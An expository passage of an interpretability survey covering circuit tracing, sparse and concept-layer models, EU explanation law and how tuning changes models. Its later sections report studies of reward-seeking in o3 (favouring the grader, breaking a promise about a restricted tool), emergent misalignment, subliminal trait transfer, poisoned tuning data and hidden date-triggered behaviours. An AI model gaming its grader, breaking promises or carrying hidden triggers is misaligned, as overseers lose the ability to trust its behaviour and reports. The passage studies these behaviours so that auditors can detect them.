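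Making a model's weights sparse greatly reduces its capability. Gao and colleagues call their sparse models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and doubt that they will ever match the best models. For a given number of weights, a sparser model is easier to read but worse at predicting text. Larger sparse models improve this tradeoff, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that in November 2026 nobody still knew how to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Researchers have also begun to study whether single weights in such models have meanings of their own, and *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tentatively concludes that they do.

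The startup Guide Labs reports a much smaller trade-off for a less demanding kind of readability. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the 8-billion-parameter model Steerling-8B. Just before the model chooses its words, its activations pass through a layer trained to represent some 33,000 named concepts. The score for each possible word is the sum of contributions from these concepts and from an unlabeled part, so a developer can see exactly how much each concept added and turn it up or down. The layer takes up 4 percent of the parameters. On benchmarks, the model came within about 10 percent of similar-sized models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

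But an ordinary transformer computes how strongly each concept is present. If Steerling-8B refused a loan because of a concept labelled "unstable income", the bank could see that the concept had lowered the score but not what in the network had activated it. Rudin's one-sentence model has no such hidden stage.

### When a person is owed an explanation

Someone refused a loan wants to know why, and the model's average accuracy doesn't explain that decision. Amodei cites mortgage assessments as a use the law rules out because lenders must be able to explain their decisions. EU law is less restrictive than that.

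The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect a person. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. The person is also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A bank therefore can't avoid the rules just by having an employee approve a model's recommendation.

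In February 2025 the court explained what the information must include. A mobile phone company in Austria had turned down a customer after an automated credit check, and the court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but showing how far different personal data would have changed the result might be.

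A language model can meet that last standard without anyone looking inside it. A bank that refused an applicant with a monthly income of €2,400 could rerun the application with other incomes and report that the model would have approved it at €2,700. This method is less reliable than it would be with a scoring formula, because a language model's answer can also change with irrelevant wording or the random choice of tokens. The rerun shows what would have changed the decision, but that is only part of the principles behind it. The bank could ask the model to explain the refusal, but the explanation may not match the computation that produced it. A safer design would use the language model only to extract figures from the applicant's documents and leave the decision to a simple scorecard.

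Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people seriously affected by a decision the right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, even when a person makes the final decision. The right covers high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the main rules for these uses to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not in the postponed chapter, but it depends on that chapter's definition of "high-risk", so people probably can't use it before then. Article 86 doesn't require an explanation of how the model works internally. A bank could probably comply by explaining what the model was asked to assess, which facts counted and what the employee did with the result.

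### What would change their minds

Christiano has described most specifically what failure would look like. He thinks ARC's bet is specific enough that, if it is going to fail, there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, or by August 2027. ARC has also published a test that others can attempt, which is to estimate the accuracy of the 432-parameter network at least as efficiently as random testing does. If no one can do this, it will be hard to argue that anyone should wait for a full explanation of a model with billions of parameters before relying on it.

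Hendrycks and Hiscott think the field should be funded according to its record, so the best answer to them would be a success that carried over to larger networks. To convince them, a mechanistic method would have to beat simpler ones on a problem that matters and keep working on new data. Nanda has asked for much the same, and says he would welcome a complicated method that demonstrably worked.

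Amodei and Gao would have reason to reconsider if deployed models went several years without a serious failure that ordinary tests had missed, even as the models became better at recognising tests. The Sonnet 4.5 result already counts against this, though Anthropic caught the problem before release. Rudin would have reason to reconsider if a readable model, after a serious attempt to build one, did clearly worse than an opaque one on a high-stakes decision. Reading long, messy documents may be such a case. Tests of a much larger version of Steerling-8B, run by someone other than Guide Labs, would show whether readable models can handle that work.

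Some disagreement would remain even with all of this evidence, because people differ on how much risk is acceptable. An insurer may tolerate one wrong answer in a thousand if its human staff make as many mistakes and customers can appeal. Amodei considers it "basically unacceptable" for people to be totally ignorant of how AI systems work when those systems are central to the economy and national security and act largely on their own. Even so, he doesn't want governments to require interpretability checks yet, because it isn't clear what companies should have to do.

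## Whether readable parts add up to an understood model

Even if Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main function, researchers explaining an answer still have to find out which parts contributed to it and how they affected one another. Researchers have done this for some answers, but they disagree about whether they can do it for most of what a large model does, or whether the interactions become too numerous to follow. Hilton's estimate that researchers understand only a tiny fraction of the best models fits the second view.

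### Tracing one answer

Circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in March 2025, is the most ambitious attempt to connect the parts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. In one example, Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

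The researchers begin by replacing the feed-forward layers with something easier to read. They train a cross-layer transcoder, which is a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives. A transcoder looks at what goes into a feed-forward step and predicts what will come out, so it can take over the step's work. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and every later one:

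m̂(i) = Σ D(k→i) f(k), summed over k = 1, …, i

Here m̂(i) is the predicted output of the feed-forward step in layer i, f(k) is the list of feature strengths at layer k, and D(k→i) contains the vectors that those features add at layer i. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

This substitute is too inaccurate to stand in for the model. In a smaller research model with 18 layers, using the largest transcoder led to the same next token on only half of the test prompts. So for each prompt they study, the researchers add the missing amounts back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, and copy the attention patterns from the real model. These corrections guarantee that the substitute gives exactly the real model's output on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way.

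The researchers then draw a graph of influences, called an attribution graph. One feature's direct influence on another is the first feature's activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. If a Dallas feature has an activation of 3 and its connection to a Texas feature has a strength of 0.5, it adds 1.5 to the Texas feature's input. With the attention patterns fixed, these amounts add up, so the researchers can divide a feature's input exactly among its sources.

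Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links, so the researchers prune it. To decide what to keep, they estimate how much each feature affects the answer along every route. Suppose the Dallas features supply half of the input to the Texas features, which supply 40 percent of the input to the features that make the model output "Austin". That route then accounts for 20 percent of the input to the "Austin" features. Pruning usually removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

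In the pruned graph for the Dallas prompt, the Dallas features activate Texas features, while the word "capital" activates features for naming a capital. The Texas and capital features then activate the features for saying "Austin". The Dallas features also activate the "Austin" features directly, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a simple association.

The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers have to test it on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This would be hard to explain if Haiku had only memorised a sentence about Dallas.

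The method can also surprise the people using it. When Haiku had to end a line with a rhyme for "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it wrote the line's first word. Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to choose a rhyme when it reached the end of the line. They found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

### Why most prompts resist

Lindsey and colleagues report that they gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words. At three hours each, a thousand prompts would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work.

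Many of the failures involve attention. Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. In the graph, this choice traced back to a feature for text that follows "(b)" and to nothing about 1945. The graph missed how the model had used attention to pick out the right option, because the method copies attention patterns without explaining them.

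In other cases the transcoder is a poor substitute for the model, and the computation it fails to reproduce appears as error nodes. Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for password-stealing malware, but nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what triggered the refusal. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because attackers write strange prompts and the transcoder is likely to be least accurate on those.

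A graph also explains only one prompt. To test whether its parts carry over to other prompts, Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", and found that no feature was active on all of them. Features in larger transcoders were even more specialised. A larger transcoder captures more of the model, but it also gives researchers more features to combine. The team also looked for connections that hold across all prompts, but found most of them hard to understand, except in narrow areas such as adding two-digit numbers.

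### What later work has added

Some of these gaps have narrowed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) explains attention patterns through pairs of features, one at each of the two tokens involved, and adds this information to the graphs. This makes the analysis more complex. If 235 features are active at each token, a single link between two tokens can involve up to about 55,000 pairs.

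Researchers outside Anthropic can now check the method too. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that draws the graphs for popular open-weight models. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath discuss replications and extensions by researchers at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

In its July 2026 paper on the J-lens, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic looked for the part of the activations that matters most for reasoning instead of tracing everything. The lens gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. At a typical point in the middle layers, about 25 of these directions were active, and together they accounted for less than 10 percent of the variation in the activations. Anthropic calls this part the J-space and compares it to the "global workspace" in a theory from neuroscience,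 a small channel through which many specialised brain processes share information.

One test used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens found it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54 percent in the smaller Haiku 4.5, so larger models were no harder to read on this narrow task.

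The team also checked whether the other 90 percent of the activations had the same effect undetected. They represented each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split that representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part made up only 10 to 15 percent of the representation, but swapping it changed 61 percent of the answers as predicted. Swapping the outside part changed 28 percent, and only 6 percent when the team held the relevant J-space directions fixed.

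This is good news for anyone who hopes to monitor a model's reasoning without understanding all of it, but much of what a model does bypasses the J-space. In one experiment, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage with a question about it, and swapped the Spanish direction for the French one on the question's tokens. With this swap, the model said the passage was in French when asked to name the language, but it wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. So the model also held the information about the language somewhere the swap didn't reach.

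The researchers cannot predict whether a given task will use the J-space. They warn that a harmful behaviour could bypass the J-space if training reinforced it enough to make it automatic. The lens also lists concepts without showing how they relate. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" is easy to interpret, but "user", "doctor" and "wrong" could mean several things.

### More neurons for each token

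The evidence on size comes from inneratom-ai's November 2026 test of 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Goodfire had found that removing most of one model's weaker activations raised its loss by only 2.9 percent. inneratom-ai used that increase as a limit and measured how many neurons each model needed on each token to stay within it. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families of dense models (those without experts).

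| Family | Smallest and largest model (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The increases differ partly because the families cover different size ranges. The largest model has 100 times as many parameters as the smallest in the Gemma family, but only four times as many in the Granite family.

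Giving a nearly complete account of one token takes more work in larger models. The account needs about 14,000 neurons in the smallest Gemma model and 286,000 in the largest, so the number of possible pairs rises from about 98 million to 41 billion. The neurons in most pairs probably have little effect on each other, but anyone explaining the token has to find the pairs where they do. Individual neurons in the larger models aren't necessarily harder to read, and could even have clearer roles, because the researchers didn't examine what each one responds to.

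The limit is also rather strict. Larger models usually start with a lower loss, so a 2.9 percent rise allows them a smaller absolute error. And a researcher who wants to explain one behaviour doesn't need to account for the rest of the model's behaviour. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 of a model's 458,752 neurons to explain verb agreement. The result is evidence against finding a complete explanation, but much weaker evidence against finding narrow ones.

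### Telling a true explanation from a plausible one

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard software found places in its brain that seemed to respond. The researchers had made many comparisons, and at the usual 5 percent threshold, about 50 in 1,000 will look significant by chance.

Méloux and colleagues got a similar result from the language model BERT after giving it random parameters. When they fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe could predict this with some success. A standard statistical correction would remove the chance correlations, but the probe might still work. A random network's activations retain information about the words in a sentence, so the probe can learn to recognise "terrible".

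Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on several of the open Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random parameters. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge whether the researchers had correctly marked the words on which the feature fired. In many settings, the scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers fed a model fresh random numbers in place of each word.

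Features in the random networks often fired on one particular word, so a description that named the word would accurately predict when they fired. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, which suggests more abstract concepts, but the score didn't measure abstraction. A high score shows that a description predicts when a feature fires, but not that the model learned the feature or uses it.

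Testing a method on random networks can expose explanations of mechanisms that don't exist, but it doesn't help when several explanations fit a real one. Suppose two neurons both fire when the subject is plural, and either is enough to make the model write "have". A circuit containing either neuron alone reproduces the behaviour perfectly.

Arora and colleagues' completeness test would catch this simple case, because the behaviour would survive removing either circuit. But 200 neurons can form about 10⁶⁰ combinations, so nobody can test them all. Researchers can search toy networks exhaustively, and Méloux and colleagues report that such searches found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even in random networks.

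Circuit tracing can also give two accounts of one answer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately on each layer produced a chain of seven steps in which Copenhagen features activated one another. A cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer. The second graph is much easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that it may hide something the model does, since features for Copenhagen and Denmark seemed to reinforce each other from layer to layer.

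Méloux and colleagues want researchers to state which questions an explanation should answer, measure how often it gets them wrong, and compare it with what the same method finds in random or partly trained networks. They don't think researchers need to find the one true explanation. Their standard is sensible, and the Dallas graph partly meets it. The researchers who built the graph chose its labels and groups before they measured the effects of the interventions, and the California swap worked as the graph predicted.

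But their checks were coarse. They changed whole groups of features at once, usually in whichever range of layers gave the greatest effect. In a broader test, changes to the substitute and to the real model had similar effects one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew significantly over later layers. The evidence for a Texas step between Dallas and Austin is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the detailed connections between features.

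### Leaving the reading to AI agents

AI could do much of the labour. Goodfire's agents already experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a similar attempt for attribution graphs, which compares how their features respond to different prompts about the same concepts. Its author started the project after spending several days annotating activations by hand.

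In early 2025, Ameisen and colleagues still found human labels more reliable than automated ones, and no automatic way of grouping features met all their needs. Newer models may well do better. The team also found many errors in its own labels for arithmetic features, which it could check against every sum of two numbers below 100. One feature seemed to represent results ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Labels for different kinds of refusal are probably worse, because nobody can list every case to check them against.

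Using agents to interpret features faster won't help if they optimise for the wrong score. An agent rewarded for descriptions that predict when features fire could do well on a random network. It would be better to reward agents for predicting what happens when someone changes a feature, or how the model answers an unfamiliar prompt. Agents could also run far more interventions than people can, which would help rule out competing explanations.

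Nobody can read descriptions of 30 million features, so people would have to ask an AI agent what the features mean. That agent is itself an opaque model, and people would have good reason to trust it only if its explanations led to predictions they could check.

### What would settle the question

A convincing test would begin with a random sample of real conversations, so that nobody could choose the ones that are easy to trace. Researchers or agents would write down how the model produces one behaviour, such as when an assistant refuses a medical question. They would then use this account to predict the model's answers to new kinds of prompt and the effects of changing its activations. These predictions would have to be more accurate than those of someone who had seen only the model's earlier answers, because otherwise looking inside would have added nothing. The same procedure should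 fail on a network with random weights.

Repeating the test on increasingly large models would show whether readable parts make the whole model understandable. If the predictions stayed accurate and the explanations grew only slowly, the optimists would be right. If accuracy fell, or the work grew as fast as the neuron counts in Gemma 3, a model could consist almost entirely of readable neurons and still be impossible to understand as a whole. The existing figures don't settle this, because Lindsey and colleagues' "about a quarter" is a rough judgement about prompts they chose themselves, and the 70 percent success rate for swaps comes from 50 short factual questions.

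## Whether the effects of instruction tuning can be read inside the model

Circuit tracing can sometimes show how a finished assistant reached an answer, but developers also want to know what instruction tuning taught it. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests might learn to recognise danger, or just the wording that the dangerous requests in the training data share. Both rules give the right answers during training, so developers can't tell from those answers which one the model learned.

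### Why good answers don't reveal the rule

Pretraining has this problem too, but tuning uses far less data. In reinforcement learning on graded tasks, a thousand-token answer may receive a single score that depends on whether the result was right, not on how the model reached it.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples from other kinds of neural network. A game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run right, which worked in training because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. A network trained to detect pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray, which also worked on its training data.

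The same examples can teach different rules depending on the data around them, an effect that someone checking each example separately would miss. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, tuned an open model on examples of cheating at graded tasks, with a prompt that said the only goal was to pass the grading script. Under that prompt, the tuned model gave misaligned answers (ones that go against what its developers intend) 7 percent of the time, about as often as before tuning. When the researchers added clean examples with an ordinary prompt, so that only 20 percent of the data showed cheating, the rate rose to 16 percent. They think the model at first associated the cheating with the task, until the clean examples made the special prompt a better predictor of it.

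### How much tuning reuses

Researchers had suspected for some years that instruction tuning mostly redirects abilities learned in pretraining, because about a thousand good examples could turn a pretrained model into a passable assistant, and because refusal depended largely on one direction in the model's activations. In 2026, they found similar evidence about the assistant's character and about individual neurons.

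Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, instructed three open chat models to play 275 characters, including consultants, jesters and ghosts. Each character answered 240 questions under five different instructions, which made 1,200 answers. The researchers averaged the activations over each character's answers and compared them with the model's normal answers:

assistant axis = average for normal answers − average for answers in character

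The characters differed most along a line close to this axis, and they were arranged along it very similarly in all three models. Reviewers and consultants were near one end, and bards and ghosts near the other. The normal assistant was almost at the consultants' end. Steering a model slightly away from that end made it more likely to claim to be the character it was playing. Steering it further often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

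Lu and colleagues could repeat the analysis on the pretrained version of one of the models, Gemma 2 27B, before any instruction tuning. The main directions were nearly identical to those in the tuned version, which suggests that the arrangement of characters formed during pretraining and that tuning moved the model to a place within it. But the pretrained model was processing answers written by the tuned model, so the match shows that it distinguishes the same characters but not how readily it would play them.

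Tuning also ties the model only loosely to its assistant persona. Emotional conversations and questions about the model's own nature tended to move it away from the assistant end of the axis. In one test with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activations within their normal range along the axis made the harmful behaviour less likely. A model's position on the axis is a useful warning signal, but it measures only how closely the model resembles its usual persona. A model could stay at the assistant end and still have learned the wrong rule about drug doses.

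In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap compared models' neurons before and after tuning and found that tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining. If a neuron already promotes words about cats, for example, tuning could make the model act like a cat lover by making that neuron fire more often. An auditor could then describe the neurons once and look for changes in how the model uses them.

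Many of the tuned models in this work were adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original weights unchanged. Adapters have little capacity to build new mechanisms, so one would expect them to reuse existing ones. Long reinforcement learning runs that change every weight might build more new mechanisms.

### Emergent misalignment

If tuning redirects existing machinery, training on a narrow task can have wide effects, because the machinery may also serve other purposes. In 2025, Betley and colleagues tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes that the assistant didn't mention. The tuned model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Researchers call this effect of narrow tuning emergent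 misalignment.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control that was the most informative part of the experiment. When the researchers presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the flaws in the code alone can't explain it. One plausible explanation is that the unexplained flaws made the model more likely to act like someone who wants to cause harm, whereas the course gave an innocent reason for them.

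Other data has the same effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the change to the model can be as small as a single rank-1 adapter. Such an adapter changes a table of weights by adding the product of two lists of numbers, so training 8,192 numbers alters the 16.8 million weights in a 4,096 by 4,096 table.

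The idea that the model adopts a harmful character has causal support. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a few directions, already present before tuning, that four unrelated kinds of harmful training data had in common. Removing these directions from the activations throughout tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding them to the untuned model produced misalignment in up to 45.4 percent of answers. But blocking them in the weight updates made almost no difference, which suggests that tuning can bring out the same character through many different weight changes.

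In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on the test questions before narrow tuning predicted how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. The pretrained model's activations also predicted this. If this holds for ordinary product tuning, developers could look for likely side effects before training.

The cause remains disputed, though. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out that the proposed explanations were tested on different training setups, so they can't be compared directly. The usual score also changes substantially for the same answers depending on the judge model and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned, and it can fail to distinguish malice from a general loss of ability. The rates of 20, 27.7 and 40.7 percent are good evidence that the effects of narrow tuning spread, but they don't show which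 training data is worst.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In emergent misalignment, a careful reader could see that the training data was bad. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a case of what they call subliminal learning, where reading the data doesn't help. They instructed a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and tuned another copy of the same model on the filtered sequences. The second copy then named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent.

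A model with two parameters, a and b, shows how this can happen. Suppose its preference for owls is a, and the numbers it generates depend on a + b. In a teacher with a stronger preference for owls, a is higher by 1, so a + b is too. A student starts from the original parameters and trains to match the teacher's numbers. Both parameters affect those numbers equally, so training raises each by 0.5, which raises the student's preference for owls by 0.5.

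The student has to start from the same parameters as the teacher, or very similar ones. In another model, the numbers might depend on parameters that have nothing to do with owls. Cloud and colleagues proved that if the two models start out identical, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. If the teacher has an unwanted trait and shares its starting point with the student, filtering the text for signs of the trait may not prevent the student from acquiring it. Publishing the tuning data wouldn't be enough to reveal the trait either, so someone would have to test or inspect the student.

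### Learning to please the grader

Both effects come from experiments that tuned models on unusual data. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied a side effect of training that was closer to commercial training. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run meant to improve the model's abilities, which included no safety training.

The researchers wanted to know whether the model was learning to do what users and developers wanted or what it predicted its grader would reward. They call the second reward-seeking. It is hard to measure because both usually lead to the same answer. In one test, the user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. A late version of the model answered 4. Such a test isn't reliable, however, because a model may discount information in its prompt.

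So the researchers changed what the model had learned about its grader. They wrote fake articles and textbooks saying that graders reward a compact way of writing Python loops, called a comprehension, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. They tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents that said the reverse. Then they measured how often each copy used comprehensions:

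grader gap = rate(grader likes comprehensions, leadership dislikes them) − rate(grader dislikes them, leadership likes them)

If the first copy uses comprehensions 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A copy might also use more comprehensions because the documents mention them often, but that should affect both copies about equally, so it mostly cancels out.

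The gap tended to grow from early to late versions of o3, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the gap stayed near zero. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not to instructions in general.

The same happened in a test of honesty, where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. What the model had learned about the grader affected whether it kept its promise much more in the late version than in the early one. A model like this could do well on an honesty test because it expects the grader to reward honesty.

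Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose aims were better known. The gap for gpt-oss-120b, an open model, rose from 33 points to 86 after Redwood Research trained it to cheat for reward. The researchers also trained three models to flatter users, graders or OpenAI's leadership, and in short programming tasks the method correctly identified whom each had been trained to flatter.

These checks make the result convincing as a measurement of behaviour. But it comes from versions of o3 without safety training, so we can't infer from it how strong the tendency was in the product. The result is also consistent with both a model that values the grader's approval and one that seeks approval for some other purpose. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several similar motives are at least as plausible as reward-seeking and carry different risks.

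The method also doesn't find the rule inside the model. Anthropic has come a little closer to doing so. Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor that reads activations detected awareness of the grader in about 5 percent of the reinforcement learning episodes sampled for Claude Opus 4.8. But a model can represent its grader without optimizing for its approval.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

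Developers can look for the effects of tuning by comparing the tuned model with the version before it. Comparing individual weights isn't very informative, since tuning can change billions of them slightly, so researchers compare what the two versions compute on the same text.

One tool is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that uses a single dictionary for both models. If x and x′ are the activations of the original and the tuned model on the same token, each feature has one strength but two arrows:

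fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + e′ᵢ·x′ + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ and x̂′ = b′ + Σ fᵢd′ᵢ

If both arrows are long, the models share the feature. If dᵢ is close to zero and d′ᵢ is long, the feature seems to be new in the tuned model. But the sparsity penalty grows with the length of both arrows, so training may shrink a short dᵢ to zero even when the original model had a weak version of the feature. Researchers who corrected for this still found features specific to chat models, including several related to refusal.

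Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tried something much simpler. They ran both versions on 10,000 pieces of ordinary text and subtracted one set of activations from the other. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated

δ(j) = average of [r_tuned(j) − r_original(j)]

where r(j) is the residual stream at token j in a middle layer. The text had nothing to do with the tuning, yet the differences often revealed what the tuning had been about. For a model tuned on false facts about baking, they translated into words such as "culinary". When the researchers steered that model with the difference and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began a guide to baking cakes.

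Minder and colleagues then gave the differences to an AI agent and asked it to work out what 33 model organisms had learned. Model organisms are models that researchers train to have a known quirk or flaw. Using the differences and five questions to each model, the agent identified at least the broad purpose of the training in 91 percent of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39 percent, even with 50 questions. The first agent gave a detailed and mostly correct account in 30 percent of cases and the second in 1 percent.

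The differences are easy to read because every tuning example is about the same topic. If all the examples concern baking, the model can lower its loss by shifting towards baking on every input. Minder and colleagues tested this by removing the shift from three tuned models. All three became worse at predicting the tuning documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text.

Shone and Dunlap instead compared the models neuron by neuron. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report, they tested the method on 58 adapters with hidden behaviours and 10 clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 audited each of the 58 three times with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour in 40 percent of audits when it could see only the model's outputs, 61 percent when it could also steer the model along the directions that tuning had changed most, and 75 percent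 when it had neuron readings as well.

One adapter made the model talk about Israeli food only if the year was 2027. The audit prompts never mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times. The 75 percent figure covers only models with a hidden behaviour, so it doesn't show how often the auditor would report one in a model that has none.

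### Sparse autoencoders on chat models

Sparse autoencoders are harder to fit to tuned models than to pretrained ones. In Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests, for example, extra training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Block*, blame the way researchers prepare the autoencoder's training text. Researchers usually join documents and cut the result into blocks of equal length, often 2,048 tokens. A block might contain the end of a recipe followed by a customer's question about a refund. Attention carries information from the recipe into the activations for the question, so the autoencoder learns from a mixture that no real conversation would produce. This causes fewer problems for pretrained models because they were trained on such blocks.

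Li and colleagues processed each conversation separately, with the markers that a chat model normally sees. On a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, 21.1 percent of the resulting features were of high quality. For autoencoders trained in the old way, the share was 7.0 percent with general text and 10.2 percent with conversations, so using conversations is not enough if they are cut up. Most features still fell short even with the better method. More training might help, since these autoencoders saw only about 41 million tokens, compared with the 8 billion activations that Bricken and colleagues used for a much smaller model.

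### Whether small experiments resemble a full tuning run

Most successes at reading the effects of tuning come from models that researchers tuned on one narrow subject. Companies tune their assistants on many subjects at once, and Minder and colleagues doubt that narrowly tuned models are a good guide to these assistants. When they applied their method to broad chat tuning, they found little or no trace of the tuning. When they mixed the narrow data with an equal amount of unrelated text, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the broad subject of the narrow data.

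Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this more thoroughly. They trained small models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven methods for each quirk. The most realistic method repeated OLMo 2's preference training with some of the original examples altered or new ones added. They also used answers written by the trained models to teach the quirk to different models. These students had a different starting point from their teachers, which rules out subliminal learning.

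A quirk is easier to detect in a model that shows it more often, so the researchers adjusted the training until all versions of the model showed it about equally often. They then looked for the quirk with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

| How the model acquired the quirk | Average accuracy of the oracle |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
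| Direct training within OLMo 2's own preference stage | 10.8% |
| Learning from a trained model's answers | 16.3% |
| Learning from the answers of a model that had extra preference training | 6.0% |

How easily the oracle found a quirk therefore depended heavily on how the model had acquired it, even though the models behaved much alike. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons, the oracle did clearly worse in two, clearly better in two and about the same in four. This conflicts with what Minder and colleagues found, so this dilution can't be the only reason that broad tuning is hard to read. Szablewski and colleagues also got little usable information from sparse autoencoders.

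These are strong reasons not to apply the 91 or 75 percent figure to a commercial assistant. But the experiments used models with about a billion parameters, and a larger model might represent its quirks more clearly.

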